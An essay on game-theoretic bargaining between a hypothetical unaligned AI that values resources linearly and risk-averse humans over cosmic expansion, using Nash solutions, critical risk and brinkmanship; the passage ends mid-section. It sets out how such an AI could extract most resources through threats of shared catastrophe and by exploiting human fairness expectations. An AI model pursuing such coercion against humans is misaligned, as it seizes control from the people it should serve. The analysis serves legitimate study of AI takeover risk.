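# Risk attitudes in bargaining over space: an AI that values resources linearly against humans with diminishing returns

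## The dispute over expansion and the two kinds of value

Nearly all of the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could ever use lies around other stars. Whoever controls expansion into space therefore controls most of the long-run future, and if more than one powerful party exists at the time, they have an obvious reason to fight or bargain over it. The two parties considered here are an unaligned AI, meaning a system capable enough to pursue goals of its own that people would not endorse, and "the humans", meaning humanity together with any AI systems that work for human goals.

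Suppose neither side can easily overpower the other. Each can send out probes and can sabotage or shoot down the other's, though doing so might ruin everything for both. They can agree to divide the reachable galaxies, or one side can attempt a contested launch, in which it begins to expand against the other's resistance. That side then wins all the galaxies, loses them all, or sets off a disaster that leaves nothing for anyone.

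The worse that gamble looks to a side, the better a settlement looks, and the two sides may judge the gamble very differently. An AI that wants as much as possible of some product may value the billionth galaxy exactly as much as the first, while most people do not seem to want a billion galaxies anything like a billion times as much as one. Such an AI would take all-or-nothing gambles that people would refuse. Does that give it an advantage when the two sides threaten each other?

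### Why humans might expect a proportional share

According to one argument, what each side wants should make no difference to how much it gets. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the resources and humans control 99%. One might hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe then goes to things humans like. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each ends up with as much as the AI, so together they end up with 99%.

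All of this rests on the premise that a similarly sized group of humans can do whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain long-run influence. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in certain games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could adopt it.

A theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* supports the symmetry step. In Taylor's games, each player picks an action and a rule divides a prize among the players. The shares are nonnegative and add up to one, and the rule treats all players alike. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected prize if it knows how the minority chooses its actions, even if it knows nothing about the environment. The majority splits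 itself into k − 1 blocks of the minority's size, and each block independently draws its actions from the same probability distribution the minority uses. The k blocks are then interchangeable, so they have equal expected shares, and the minority's is at most 1/k. Setting k to 100 gives Christiano's case.

The guarantee is only proportional. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed to games in which a coalition of just under two thirds of the players cannot get more than half of the prize. Small coalitions have no comparable guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, only players who match the majority's action receive a payoff, so a majority that jointly picks a random action takes almost everything. Taylor also sees a practical difficulty, because good moves depend on a player's location and it is not obvious how to copy the resource-gathering plan of a rival who is somewhere else.

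For a dispute over launches, though, the weak point is the rule that the shares add up to one, which means nobody in Taylor's games can destroy the prize. Christiano's list of ways strategy-stealing might fail includes a case where someone can, called value-sensitive bargaining. Agents with one set of values make up 99% of the world and agents with another set make up 1%. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even split, and the majority cannot copy the threat.

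If all 99 other groups copied the threat, a hundred parties would each demand half of the universe and promise to destroy everything otherwise. They cannot all have half, so someone would carry out the threat. The outcome would still be symmetric, but every group would get nothing. The majority might instead act as one body and threaten to destroy everything unless it keeps its 99%. That threat is harder to believe, because the majority would lose the half that the minority is offering if it carried the threat out, whereas the minority, facing a proportional division, would lose only a hundredth.

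Other entries on Christiano's list also matter for a contest over space, including recklessness and human physical fragility. In a later talk on whether good values can survive competition, Joe Carlsmith treats failures of the strategy-stealing assumption as a deeper threat than negative-sum dynamics, in which rivals shrink the total by competing for it. The launch dispute involves both problems, because the strategy that the majority cannot copy is a threat to shrink the total.

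### Utility over resources

Whether a threat to destroy everything works depends on the threatened party's attitude to risk. Describing that attitude requires a utility function over resources. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an introductory essay, defines this as a function from the quantity of resources an agent controls to how good an outcome the agent could achieve with them.

If the function is a straight line, each extra unit adds as much value as the one before. Such an agent is resource-linear, and it is indifferent between getting half of the universe for certain and tossing a fair coin for all of it. If the function is concave, so that it rises ever more slowly, the agent has diminishing returns and prefers the sure half. According to the essay, this shape is natural to expect because an agent carries out its best projects first, and the best projects run out. If returns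 diminish so steeply that a small share of cosmic resources gives nearly all the possible value, the agent is satiable. If the function is convex, so that it rises ever faster, the agent prefers the coin toss.

Resource-linear agents are easy to confuse with convex ones because both will bet a universe on a coin flip, but a resource-linear agent takes large risks only for large prizes. The essay illustrates the difference with a story about a convex AI that owns everything except one house, whose last human occupant has a bomb that would destroy the reachable universe. The AI has about 900,000 billion units of memory, and the site of the house would support 300 more. Its best plan for seizing the house has a one in eighty billion chance of working. Because its utility doubles with each unit it adds, the AI attacks, and the reachable universe is destroyed. A resource-linear AI in the same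 position would leave the house alone. The site is worth about one part in three trillion of what it already owns, so it would attack only if the chance of failure were smaller than one in three trillion.

A party's dislike for a gamble can be measured by its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the party finds exactly as good as the gamble. To calculate it, one works out the gamble's expected utility and then finds the sure amount with the same utility (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2015). The certainty equivalent never exceeds the gamble's average if the utility function is concave, and equals it if the function is linear. For example, the coin toss for everything or nothing has an average of half the universe. If a party's utility is the square root of its share, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5. A sure quarter of the universe has the same utility, so the party would swap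 the toss for any sure share above a quarter.

### What the curves mean

A utility curve like this one describes an agent's preferences over gambles, not how much satisfaction the agent feels. Princeton University's lecture notes *Risk Aversion* (2009) sketch how economists construct it. For any prospect, there is exactly one probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that prospect and a gamble that gives the best available prospect with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. That p can serve as the prospect's utility. Saying that a quarter of the universe has utility 0.5 for the humans therefore means only that they are indifferent between that quarter and an even chance of the whole.

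The utility numbers therefore cannot be compared between parties. Assigning the whole universe a utility of 1 for both the AI and the humans is a choice of units, not evidence that they want it equally. It also follows that "diminishing returns" describes choices under risk. A person might in some psychological sense get as much from the second galaxy as from the first and still not want to gamble with galaxies. Aumann (2016), in *Foundations of Risk Aversion*, defines risk aversion using only an agent's preference order, partly to separate it from diminishing marginal utility.

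Aumann also finds that the usual definition works only when the goods are measured on the appropriate scale, which in general is not money. Barry O'Neill had earlier made this dependence on scale his main complaint against a whole literature in political science. In *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, a 1998 working paper that he published as an article in 2001, he observes that calling a leader risk-averse means comparing the leader with some neutral standard. Economists use indifference between a gamble and its average as that standard, but an average exists only if equal steps in the goal mean something, as they do for dollars or square kilometres. A decision to join an alliance or enter a war usually has a bundle of goals with no such scale, and O'Neill argues that talk of risk aversion is formally meaningless there.

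Even where a scale exists, there may be more than one. O'Neill's example is an investor who puts away $10,000 for ten years at an uncertain interest rate i, with utility i^(3/2). That function is convex, so the investor is risk-loving about interest rates. The final sum w, in units of $10,000, is (1 + i)^10, so the same utility in terms of w is (w^(1/10) − 1)^(3/2). O'Neill calls this function concave, which would make the investor risk-averse about money. In fact it is concave only for interest rates above 1/17, or about 5.9%, and below that the investor is risk-loving on both scales. O'Neill's point still holds above that rate, where the same investor, making the same decisions, is risk-loving about interest rates and risk-averse about money.

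The same thing can happen with space. An AI that values volume linearly is risk-neutral about volume. But if its domain is measured by the radius of the sphere it controls, its utility is proportional to the cube of the radius, so it is risk-loving about radius. Humans whose utility is the square root of volume are also risk-loving about radius, because their utility is proportional to the radius to the power 3/2. Calling an AI "risk-neutral" therefore describes its choices relative to a unit, not its character.

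Two points in O'Neill's paper make it possible to compare risk attitudes in the launch dispute. He says territory is an unobjectionable scale, with a true zero and equal steps, and a party's share of reachable resources is a kind of territory. He also offers a relative definition that needs no outside scale. He pairs the outcomes for two parties, victory with victory and defeat with defeat, and plots one party's utilities against the other's. If the points lie on a rising concave curve, the party on the vertical axis is more risk-averse. In the textbook version, given in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* (2015), a party is more risk-averse if its utility function is a concave function of the other's, or equivalently if it has the lower certainty equivalent for every gamble. If we pair the AI's getting a given share with the humans' getting the same share, humans with square-root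 utility are more risk-averse than a linear AI, whether we count in galaxies, tonnes or radii.

O'Neill also describes an examination question that students reliably get wrong. It asks whether a risk-averse person would choose a sure outcome with utility 100 or a gamble with expected utility 100. Students say the sure outcome, but the person is indifferent, because the utilities already reflect the dislike of risk. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. A resource-linear AI wants resources and has no additional desire for risk. If it launches, that alone does not show that it is bolder than its rivals, since it may just have had good odds.

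### A worked example

Let the reachable resources be one unit. The AI's utility is its share, x, and the humans' utility is the square root of their share, √y. If the two sides do not settle, there is a contested launch. The AI gets everything with probability 0.4, the humans get everything with probability 0.4, and the conflict destroys everything with probability 0.2. The odds are even so that neither side is stronger in the fight and any advantage has to come from the difference between their utility functions. The example also makes a significant simplification by treating losing to the other side and losing everything to disaster as equally bad, since both leave a share of zero.

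The AI's expected utility from the launch is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. Its utility equals its share, so its certainty equivalent is 0.40. The humans' expected utility is also 0.4 × √1 = 0.4, but their utility is the square root of their share, so their certainty equivalent is 0.4² = 0.16. The AI would therefore accept any share above 40% of the universe instead of the fight, while the humans would accept any share above 16%.

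A second human curve, 1 − e^(−100y), represents people who are satiable. Economists call this shape constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, because an agent with it makes the same choices between gambles however much it already owns. The launch is again worth almost exactly 0.4. Solving 1 − e^(−100y) = 0.4 gives y = −ln(0.6)/100, or about 0.005, so these humans would rather have 1% of the universe for certain than a 40% chance of all of it.

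All three parties rate the launch at 0.4, because it gives each of them everything with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Because their curves differ, they place different values on the alternative, a sure share in between. For several sure shares, the table shows what chance of getting everything each party would consider equally good.

| Sure share | AI, x | Humans, √y | Satiable humans, 1 − e^(−100y) |
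|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.32 | above 0.999 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 | above 0.999 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 | above 0.999 |

Both kinds of humans are more risk-averse than the AI at every share. The square-root humans are more averse to small gambles than the satiable humans below a share of 0.005, and less averse above it.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the odds of a contested launch or the shape of human preferences over galaxies. The square root and the exponential are used because they are easy to calculate with, but the examples still give a definite amount to argue about. In the square-root case, the two certainty equivalents add up to 0.56, so the remaining 0.44 of the universe could go to either side and both would still prefer the deal to the fight.

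On one view, most of that remainder goes to the AI, because the humans fear the fight more and will give up more to avoid it. The opposite view is that the humans have the stronger bargaining position, since people who need only a small part of the universe lose little if nobody expands, while an AI that values every galaxy alike loses nearly everything it wanted. Others see the difference mainly as a reason to trade, with the humans taking a small, safe share and the AI taking a larger, riskier one.

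## The case that the AI gets a larger share of any settlement

In the worked example, any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 84% of the universe leaves both sides better off than a contested launch. Bargaining theory has a standard rule for picking one deal from such a range, and the rule favours an AI that values resources linearly over humans with diminishing returns. The AI has this advantage even if it never launches anything or threatens to, as long as both sides know how each would rank the launch against every possible deal.

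### Nash's solution

The rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people who bargain equally well and know exactly what the other wants. If they cannot agree, each receives a fixed disagreement outcome. Nash proposed four conditions for a settlement between them:

- No other available deal would make both parties better off.
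- The choice of units for either party's utility makes no difference.
- If the parties' positions are mirror images of each other in utility terms, they gain equally.
- Taking away deals that the parties would not have chosen does not change the deal they choose.

Only one rule meets all four conditions: the parties settle on the deal that maximizes the product of their utility gains over the disagreement outcome.

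To prove this, we can choose units so that disagreement gives each party 0 and the deal with the largest product of gains gives each party 1, since units make no difference. No other deal can then have total gains above 2. If one did, the parties could agree on a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the original one, and the lottery's product of gains would exceed 1. So all the real deals lie inside a larger, symmetrical set that contains every imaginable deal with total gains of 2 or less. The parties would choose (1, 1) from the larger set because it is the only equal division that they could not both improve on. Since (1, 1) is also a real deal, they would still choose it after the imaginary deals were removed. This last step relies on the fourth condition, which *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides on bargaining experiments, describes as the controversial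 one.

Nash's 1950 model assumes that neither party can affect the other without the other's consent, and a launch violates that assumption. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to threats. For now, we can treat the launch, at its fixed odds, as what happens if talks fail. Then only the humans' utility curve changes from one case to the next.

### How diminishing returns move the split

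Suppose the humans are resource-linear too. The launch is worth 0.4 to each side, so if the AI gets x, its gain is x − 0.4 and the humans' gain is (1 − x) − 0.4. The product of the gains, (x − 0.4)(0.6 − x), is largest at x = 0.5. Each side gets half the universe, which is 0.1 more than the launch was worth to it.

Now give the humans square-root utility. The launch is still worth 0.4 to them, but a share of 1 − x is worth √(1 − x), so the parties maximise

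(x − 0.4)(√(1 − x) − 0.4).

Writing s for √(1 − x) turns this into (0.6 − s²)(s − 0.4). Setting the derivative to zero gives 3s² − 0.8s − 0.6 = 0, and the positive solution is s = 0.6. The humans' share is s², or 0.36, and the AI gets 0.64.

Starting from an equal split, moving 1% of the universe from the humans to the AI raises the AI's gain from 0.10 to 0.11, or by 10%, and lowers the humans' gain from about 0.307 to 0.300, or by about 2%. The product of the gains therefore rises, so the equal split no longer holds. Further transfers keep raising the product until the AI has 64%, where moving another 1% would raise the AI's gain and lower the humans' gain by the same proportion, about 4%.

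Most of the shift comes from the humans' low valuation of the launch, which they consider no better than a sure 16% of the universe. If they rated it that low but valued all sure shares linearly, the two sides would split the difference between 40% and 84%, and the AI would get 62%. The diminishing value of extra galaxies within the bargaining range adds only two more points. The chance of disaster changes the AI's share by only a few points. The AI would get about 63% if the launch were a fair fight with no risk of disaster, and 67% if it were certain to destroy everything.

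### The general result and its conditions

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this pattern does not depend on the square root. Rausser and Simon (2016) restate the theorem in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*. In the theorem, two parties divide a fixed quantity, and each cares only about its own share. Both have smooth, concave utility functions and maximise expected utility. If they fail to agree, both get nothing, which is the worst outcome for each. If one party is replaced by someone who is more risk-averse across the whole range of outcomes, Nash's solution gives the replacement less and the opponent more, whoever the opponent is.

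The theorem compares two possible human sides facing the same AI, so it does not imply that the AI gets more than half. Suppose the humans would win a launch with probability 0.6 and the AI with probability 0.2. In a settlement, humans who value resources linearly would keep 70% of the universe, while humans whose utility is the square root of their share would keep 57%. The AI's share would therefore be 43% instead of 30%, which is still less than the humans' share.

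The theorem assumes that disagreement gives both sides nothing for certain, but in these examples disagreement leads to a launch, which is a gamble. This makes the humans' position worse. According to Rausser and Simon, a party bargains harder when a small change in its share makes a larger proportional difference to its gain. Greater risk aversion makes that proportional difference smaller even when the fallback is certain. When the fallback is a gamble, greater risk aversion also lowers the value of walking away, so any given deal is a larger gain and a small concession matters even less.

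The AI's larger share also depends little on Nash's controversial condition. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced that condition in 1975 and derived a different rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the same result about risk aversion for this rule. If a party's largest possible gain is the best deal the other side would still accept, the rule again gives the AI 64% and the square-root humans 36%, to the nearest percent.

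Even so, Rausser and Simon consider the result fragile, because it requires one party to be more risk-averse across the whole range. A party that is more averse to almost every gamble may still be the tougher bargainer if it is not more averse to gambles that could end in breakdown or in a deal barely better than breakdown. One of their examples is a person who desperately wants an agreement and hardly cares which. This person's utility rises steeply over the first small share, then slowly and linearly.

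Suppose the humans get 99% of all possible value from the first 1% of the universe. Above that 1% they are risk-neutral, so they would be indifferent between a sure 40% and a coin toss between 20% and 60%. Yet when I put this utility curve into Nash's formula with the launch as the fallback, they get exactly 1%.

The settlement therefore depends on how people feel about losing that first small share. We can infer very little about this from their willingness to gamble with large shares.

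### Why risk matters when nobody gambles

The deal in the example divides the resources with certainty, so it may seem odd that anyone's attitude to risk affects it. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, raise this puzzle about the whole literature. The economist Alvin Roth had answered that bargainers face "strategic risk" because neither knows what the other will do, so each sees some chance that talks will fail. Volij and Winter reply that the model doesn't include those chances.

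They then use Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice to separate dislike of risk from diminishing returns. In this theory, people value each extra dollar equally, and a risk-averse person gives the chance of a good outcome less weight than its actual probability. When two such risk-averse people divide a dollar and get nothing if they disagree, their degree of risk aversion doesn't affect the split. If both are risk-loving, the one who becomes more risk-loving gets less, the opposite of the usual result.

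This would be a serious objection if failed talks left both sides with nothing for certain, but here they lead to a launch with an uncertain outcome. Suppose humans value every galaxy equally but treat a 40% chance of winning as if it were 16%. The launch is then worth 0.16 to them, while a sure share is worth its face value, so the sides maximise (x − 0.4)(0.84 − x), where x is the AI's share. The AI gets 62% and the humans 38%, nearly the same as with square-root utility. Whichever theory of risk one prefers, the humans' dislike of risk lowers their share because they face the gamble if talks fail.

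Other bargaining models give different answers. Martin Osborne studied a war of attrition in which the parties lack full information about each other, and found that a rise in one party's risk aversion can leave the opponent worse off. A party may even want to seem more risk-averse than it is. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* (2008) contains a similar reversal in a model where the parties have full information and take turns making offers. The AI's advantage therefore holds under Nash's solution and similar ones, and could disappear if the actual negotiations worked differently.

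### Losing share and losing value

Satiable humans, with utility 1 − e^(−100y), give up far more of the universe. If they get a share y, the AI gains 0.6 − y and they gain 0.6 − e^(−100y). The product of these gains is largest at y ≈ 0.045.

| Humans' utility | Humans' share | Utility of that share to them | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| √y | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 1 − e^(−100y) | 0.045 | 0.99 | 0.955 |

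Each row of the table describes humans with different preferences, so the rise in their utility down the table, as their share falls, does not mean that satiable people are better off than resource-linear ones. The AI's preferences are the same in every row, so its utility can be compared across rows, and it does better against satiable humans. Rausser and Simon define toughness this way, by how little utility a bargainer leaves to a given opponent.

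Whether the humans lose anything depends on whose standard we use. The satiable humans see little difference between half of the universe and 4.5% of it. They would be indifferent between a sure 4.5% and a gamble with a 99% chance of half and a 1% chance of nothing. The humans with square-root utility lose more by their own standard, although they give up much less of the universe. They would be indifferent between a sure 36% and a gamble with an 85% chance of half and a 15% chance of nothing.

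A person who wants as many flourishing lives as possible might value resources linearly, and would see the settlement for satiable humans as a disaster because it gives up 91% of what an equal split would have provided. If most people are satiable and a minority is not, a negotiator who represents the majority's preferences will give away galaxies that the minority wanted very much. The same loss occurs if the negotiator is wrong about what people would want on reflection. The humans could not get half by falsely claiming to value resources linearly, because Nash's solution assumes that the AI knows their preferences.

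The case for an AI advantage is strongest as a claim about resources. It supports a claim about human welfare only if the extra resources would have been worth a lot to people. The more satiable humans are, the larger the AI's share, but the less the extra resources would have been worth to them.

### When the settlement is itself a gamble

Risk aversion can also improve a party's terms. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied deals that are lotteries and might leave a party worse off than if it had refused. A more risk-averse party needs better terms to compensate it for the risk of such a deal, and it gets them under Nash's solution.

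For example, suppose that if talks fail, nobody expands and each side keeps 1% of the universe for certain. Suppose also that neither side could police a border, so they cannot divide the rest. The only possible deal is a lottery in which the humans win everything with probability p and the AI wins everything otherwise. If the humans lose the lottery, they also lose the 1% they could have kept.

That 1% is worth 0.01 to resource-linear humans, 0.10 to square-root humans and 0.63 to satiable humans. A chance p of everything is worth p to all of them. The AI gains 0.99 − p, so Nash's solution gives resource-linear humans a 50% chance of winning, square-root humans 54.5% and satiable humans 81%. Satiable humans now get the best terms because the 1% they give up by agreeing is worth the most to them.

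The reversal occurs in this example because the fallback is safe and the parties cannot avoid the risk in the deal. If they could divide the universe, they would agree on a sure division, and the humans, with their square-root utility, would get only 37%.

The risk that a deal will be broken does not turn the humans' risk aversion into an advantage if having no deal is riskier still. In the contested launch, the humans have a 60% chance of ending up with nothing if there is no deal. If any settlement carried a 5% chance that the AI would break it and take everything, the square-root humans would negotiate a share of 38%, up from 36% without that risk. Resource-linear humans in the same position would negotiate 53%. For Roth and Rothblum's reversal to help the humans, the situation without a deal would have to be something like a stable stalemate, and expanding under the deal would have to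 be the more dangerous option.

### Experiments with human bargainers

Economists have tested these predictions on people. *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1985) reports three experiments, and *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) describes the design. The experimenters measured each participant's risk aversion with a set of choices, typically between $5 for certain and a lottery with prizes of $16 and $4. They then paired more risk-averse participants with less risk-averse ones.

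Each pair bargained over lottery tickets. A participant with 70% of the tickets had a 70% chance of a large prize and a 30% chance of a small one. If the pair did not agree in time, each participant received a disagreement prize. In one game this was smaller than the small prize, so any agreement was better than none. In the other it was larger, so a participant who agreed could lose the lottery and end up with less than the disagreement prize. Nash's theory predicts that the more risk-averse participant will get better terms in the second game, for the reason Roth and Rothblum give.

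The results went in the predicted direction, but Murnighan and colleagues call the support modest. They found that risk aversion mattered less at these stakes than focal points, which are divisions that stand out to both sides as natural or fair.

Earlier experiments show how strong focal points can be. Roth and Malouf (1979) used games in which each player had only two possible prizes and the players bargained over lottery tickets that set their chances of winning the larger one. Attitudes to risk cannot affect such games, because those attitudes only matter when someone has to weigh a middling outcome against a better and a worse one. Nash's solution therefore gives each player half of the tickets, however large the prizes are. When the players did not know each other's prizes, they agreed on splits close to half. When they knew that the prizes were unequal, agreements clustered around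 either an equal split of the tickets or a split that gave both players the same expected winnings.

In a later version by Roth and Murnighan (1982), one player could win $20 and the other $5. When the $5 player knew both prizes, many pairs gave the $20 player only 20% of the tickets. This knowledge should have made no difference under Nash's theory, but it moved those agreements by 30 percentage points. By comparison, replacing resource-linear humans with square-root humans moves the split in the space example by 14 points.

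Focal points seem to work through what people expect others to accept. Roth and Schoumaker (1983) had participants play 15 games against a computer that they believed was another person. According to *Nash Bargaining*, the program steered some participants towards equal splits and others towards 20–80 splits. The participants then played each other and could see their opponents' recent results. Roth thinks the results support the idea that information about prizes matters because it changes which demands seem credible.

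A newer experiment more closely resembles a deal in which humans take a safe share and the AI takes a risky remainder. In Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl's *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (2014), pairs of students bargained over an uncertain sum that averaged €20. One student received a fixed payment, and the other received whatever remained once the sum was known. In the riskiest version, the sum was equally likely to be €12 or €28. Pairs that did not agree within four minutes got nothing.

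As Nash's theory predicts, students on the fixed payment got less if they were more risk-averse, and more if their opponents were. The more risk-averse among them also demanded less and made larger concessions. On average, the fixed payment was less than half of the expected sum, and it fell as the risk to the other student grew, so the students who bore the risk were compensated for it. To the experimenters' surprise, the least risk-averse of the students who bore the risk benefited most. The experimenters suggest that their opponents may not have been able to see how little they minded the risk, and so gave them what an average person would have needed. An AI that takes the risky remainder might be overcompensated in the same way, if humans assume that it dislikes risk as much as they do.

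Pairs failed to agree in about 4% of cases when the sum was certain and in nearly 20% when it was riskiest. Under Nash's solution, talks never fail, because two fully informed and rational parties always reach a deal that both prefer. If talks over space failed a fifth of the time and led to the contested launch, the AI's expected share would fall from 64% to about 59%. That is still more than the half it would get from humans who also valued resources linearly, in talks that never failed.

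We cannot estimate the size of the AI's advantage from these experiments. The satiable humans' large concessions depend entirely on how they value a galaxy compared with a thousand galaxies, and we can infer almost nothing about that from someone's choices between $5 and a lottery for $16. Roth left open whether risk aversion would matter more with larger prizes. Participants who refused to settle risked only a few dollars, while the people in the space example would be risking everything they have.

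The findings on focal points are even harder to apply to an AI. The participants were people who shared ideas about fairness, and when Roth, Malouf and Murnighan (1981) described the prizes in an artificial currency instead of money, information about the prizes no longer had the same effect. An AI might not be drawn to an equal split, or might favour another division, such as one in proportion to each side's current resources. If it did not care about fairness but knew that humans did, it could propose whichever division gave it the most while still seeming natural to them.

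## The case that the AI can outlast humans in a contest of risk

Nash's solution identifies a deal but doesn't describe how the two sides reach it. In a real dispute over space, they might never discuss how to divide it. Each might announce the share it means to take, assemble its probes and interceptors, and wait for the other to back down while the risk of accidental war grows. The second argument for an AI advantage is that the humans should back down first in such a contest if the AI will tolerate a higher chance of disaster than they will.

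### Threats that leave something to chance

Suppose each side demands 80% of the universe and offers 20% to the other, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. Neither side can credibly threaten to cause the disaster on purpose, because 20% is better than nothing for both the humans and the AI.

Nuclear strategists faced the same difficulty during the Cold War. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, threatening to start an all-out war meant threatening suicide. The two countries still had disputes and ways to put pressure on each other. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2003) presents the economist Thomas Schelling's explanation of how they could do this. A state that cannot credibly threaten to start a catastrophe can credibly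 take steps that might lead to one, such as fighting a limited war that could get out of hand. Schelling called these "threats that leave something to chance". Both sides share the danger, and each repeatedly chooses whether to quit or accept a little more risk in the hope that the other side quits.

Strategists call this brinkmanship, and Powell thinks people can engage in it without being daredevils. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's account of the Cuban missile crisis, in which American officials believed that war could come without either side deciding to start one. They accepted some risk of war and deliberately used it to limit Soviet options. They were very reluctant to go on, but even more reluctant to back down. An AI could likewise win this kind of contest even if it disliked taking part.

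In space, the equivalent steps might be moving interceptors close to the other side's launch sites or giving automated systems the authority to fire. The reachable universe could then be destroyed without anyone deciding to destroy it.

### Critical risk

How much danger should a side put up with? Suppose it expects that if it holds firm, there will be a disaster with probability p, and otherwise the other side will concede. Holding firm is worth (1 − p) × (utility of winning) + p × (utility of disaster). The side should hold firm as long as this is at least as much as the utility of conceding. The highest p that satisfies the condition is its critical risk:

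critical risk = (utility of winning − utility of conceding) / (utility of winning − utility of disaster)

For the AI, which values resources linearly, winning is worth 0.8, conceding is worth 0.2 and disaster is worth 0, so its critical risk is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. For humans with square-root utility, winning is worth √0.8, or about 0.89, and conceding is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, so their critical risk is 0.50. If holding firm meant a 60% chance of disaster, the AI would hold firm and the humans would concede and take 20%.

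We can compare the AI's critical risk with the humans' even though we cannot compare their utilities. The formula divides one difference in a party's utility by another, so the units cancel and the result is a probability.

Powell calls the same quantity resolve. He writes it as (w + s)/(w + d), where w is the payoff from prevailing, s is the loss from submitting and d is the loss from disaster. In his model, no crisis occurs if both sides know who has more resolve, even if they don't know the exact values. The less resolute side can see that its opponent will outlast it however far it pushes, so it gains nothing by running any risk and gives in at the start. The AI would therefore get its 80% without making a dangerous move.

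### One concession at a time

The humans do worse here than the 36% they got from Nash's solution with the contested launch as the fallback, partly because the contest allowed only two outcomes, an 80–20 split in favor of one side or the other. If the sides can revise their demands, critical risk leads to a different result.

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed a rule for this in 1930, in a study of wage disputes, and John Harsanyi discussed it alongside Nash's theory in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (1956). The rule is that the side with the lower critical risk makes the next concession, giving up just enough that its critical risk is no longer the lower one. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) presents this sequence of compromises as an attempt to describe how a negotiation might actually proceed, which Nash's conditions leave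 out. Zeuthen's formula is the same as Schelling's, but the risk in Zeuthen's rule is that the opponent will not budge and talks will collapse, whereas Schelling's comes from accidents and loss of control.

In the example, the humans have the lower critical risk, so they must concede first. They reduce their demand from 80% to just under 49%, where both critical risks are about 0.36. If they go slightly lower, the AI has the lower critical risk and must reduce its own demand. The two sides continue in this way until the AI demands two thirds and the humans demand one third.

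This is also Nash's solution if the alternative to a deal is certain disaster, and a little algebra explains why. With disaster worth zero, a side's critical risk is 1 minus the ratio of two utilities, what it would get from its opponent's proposal divided by what it would get from its own. The humans' critical risk is therefore lower than the AI's exactly when

(AI's utility × humans' utility) under the AI's proposal > (AI's utility × humans' utility) under the humans' proposal.

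In Zeuthen's version, the side whose proposal has the smaller product must improve it, so the process ends at the division with the largest product. Nash's solution selects the same division, so Zeuthen's argument from critical risk is not independent evidence for an AI advantage. Anyone who doubts Nash's solution has reason to doubt Zeuthen's argument as well.

One doubt about Zeuthen's rule is that its bargainers compare complete victory with complete surrender at every step, even though they have just watched each other make partial concessions. Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, objects that over several rounds the rule suits only bargainers who "almost perversely ignore" the earlier offers. Humans who had just given up 31 percentage points in one step would presumably expect something in return, and an AI that had just received them might well hold out for more. In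 Saraydar's own version, the wage only has to fall within a range, bounded by the wages that maximise each side's expected gain from refusing to concede.

Comparing critical risks is better for predicting who will concede than how much they will concede. The humans get 20% if they must accept or reject an 80–20 division outright, but 33% if they can bargain by Zeuthen's rule.

### How far threats can push satiable humans

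Satiable humans, with utility 1 − e^(−100y), give in to the 80–20 demand almost immediately. A fifth of the universe provides nearly everything they could want, so their critical risk is about two in a billion.

Humans will accept much more risk when the demand cuts into what they need. If conceding would leave them 1% of the universe, their critical risk is about 0.37. If it would leave them 0.1%, their critical risk is about 0.90, which is higher than the linear AI's in the original dispute.

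Whether the humans outlast the AI also depends on how much they demand. The last two columns of the table give the AI's critical risk when the humans hold out for 80% of the universe and when they hold out for only 5%. The humans' critical risk differs by at most 0.01 between the two cases, because 5% is worth almost as much to them as 80%.

| Share left to the humans if they concede | Satiable humans' critical risk | AI's critical risk if the humans demand 80% | AI's critical risk if the humans demand 5% |
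|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 0.000000002 | 0.75 | no dispute |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

In the middle row, if the humans demand 80%, the AI would lose most of the universe by conceding, so it will outlast them and leave them with 1%. If they demand 5%, the AI can keep 95% by conceding and would be foolish to run even a 5% risk of disaster for the rest, so the humans win easily.

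When satiable humans demand far more than they need, they make the AI more willing to hold out without becoming more willing themselves. If they demand 80%, the AI could offer them as little as 0.2% and still outlast them. If they demand 5%, it could push them down only to about 4.2%, which would still give them more than 98% of all the value they could ever get. Threats can therefore push satiable humans down towards the point of satiation, but it is hard to push them far below it unless the humans have made the AI's alternative very bad.

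This protection depends on how steep the curve is near zero. It would not help people who would be content with a small share but could also bear to lose it, if such people exist.

### Linear and reckless

Christiano considers recklessness a minor threat to strategy-stealing. An agent that does not mind if everything is destroyed can run risks that humans would refuse, so humans cannot copy its strategy without giving up what they care about.

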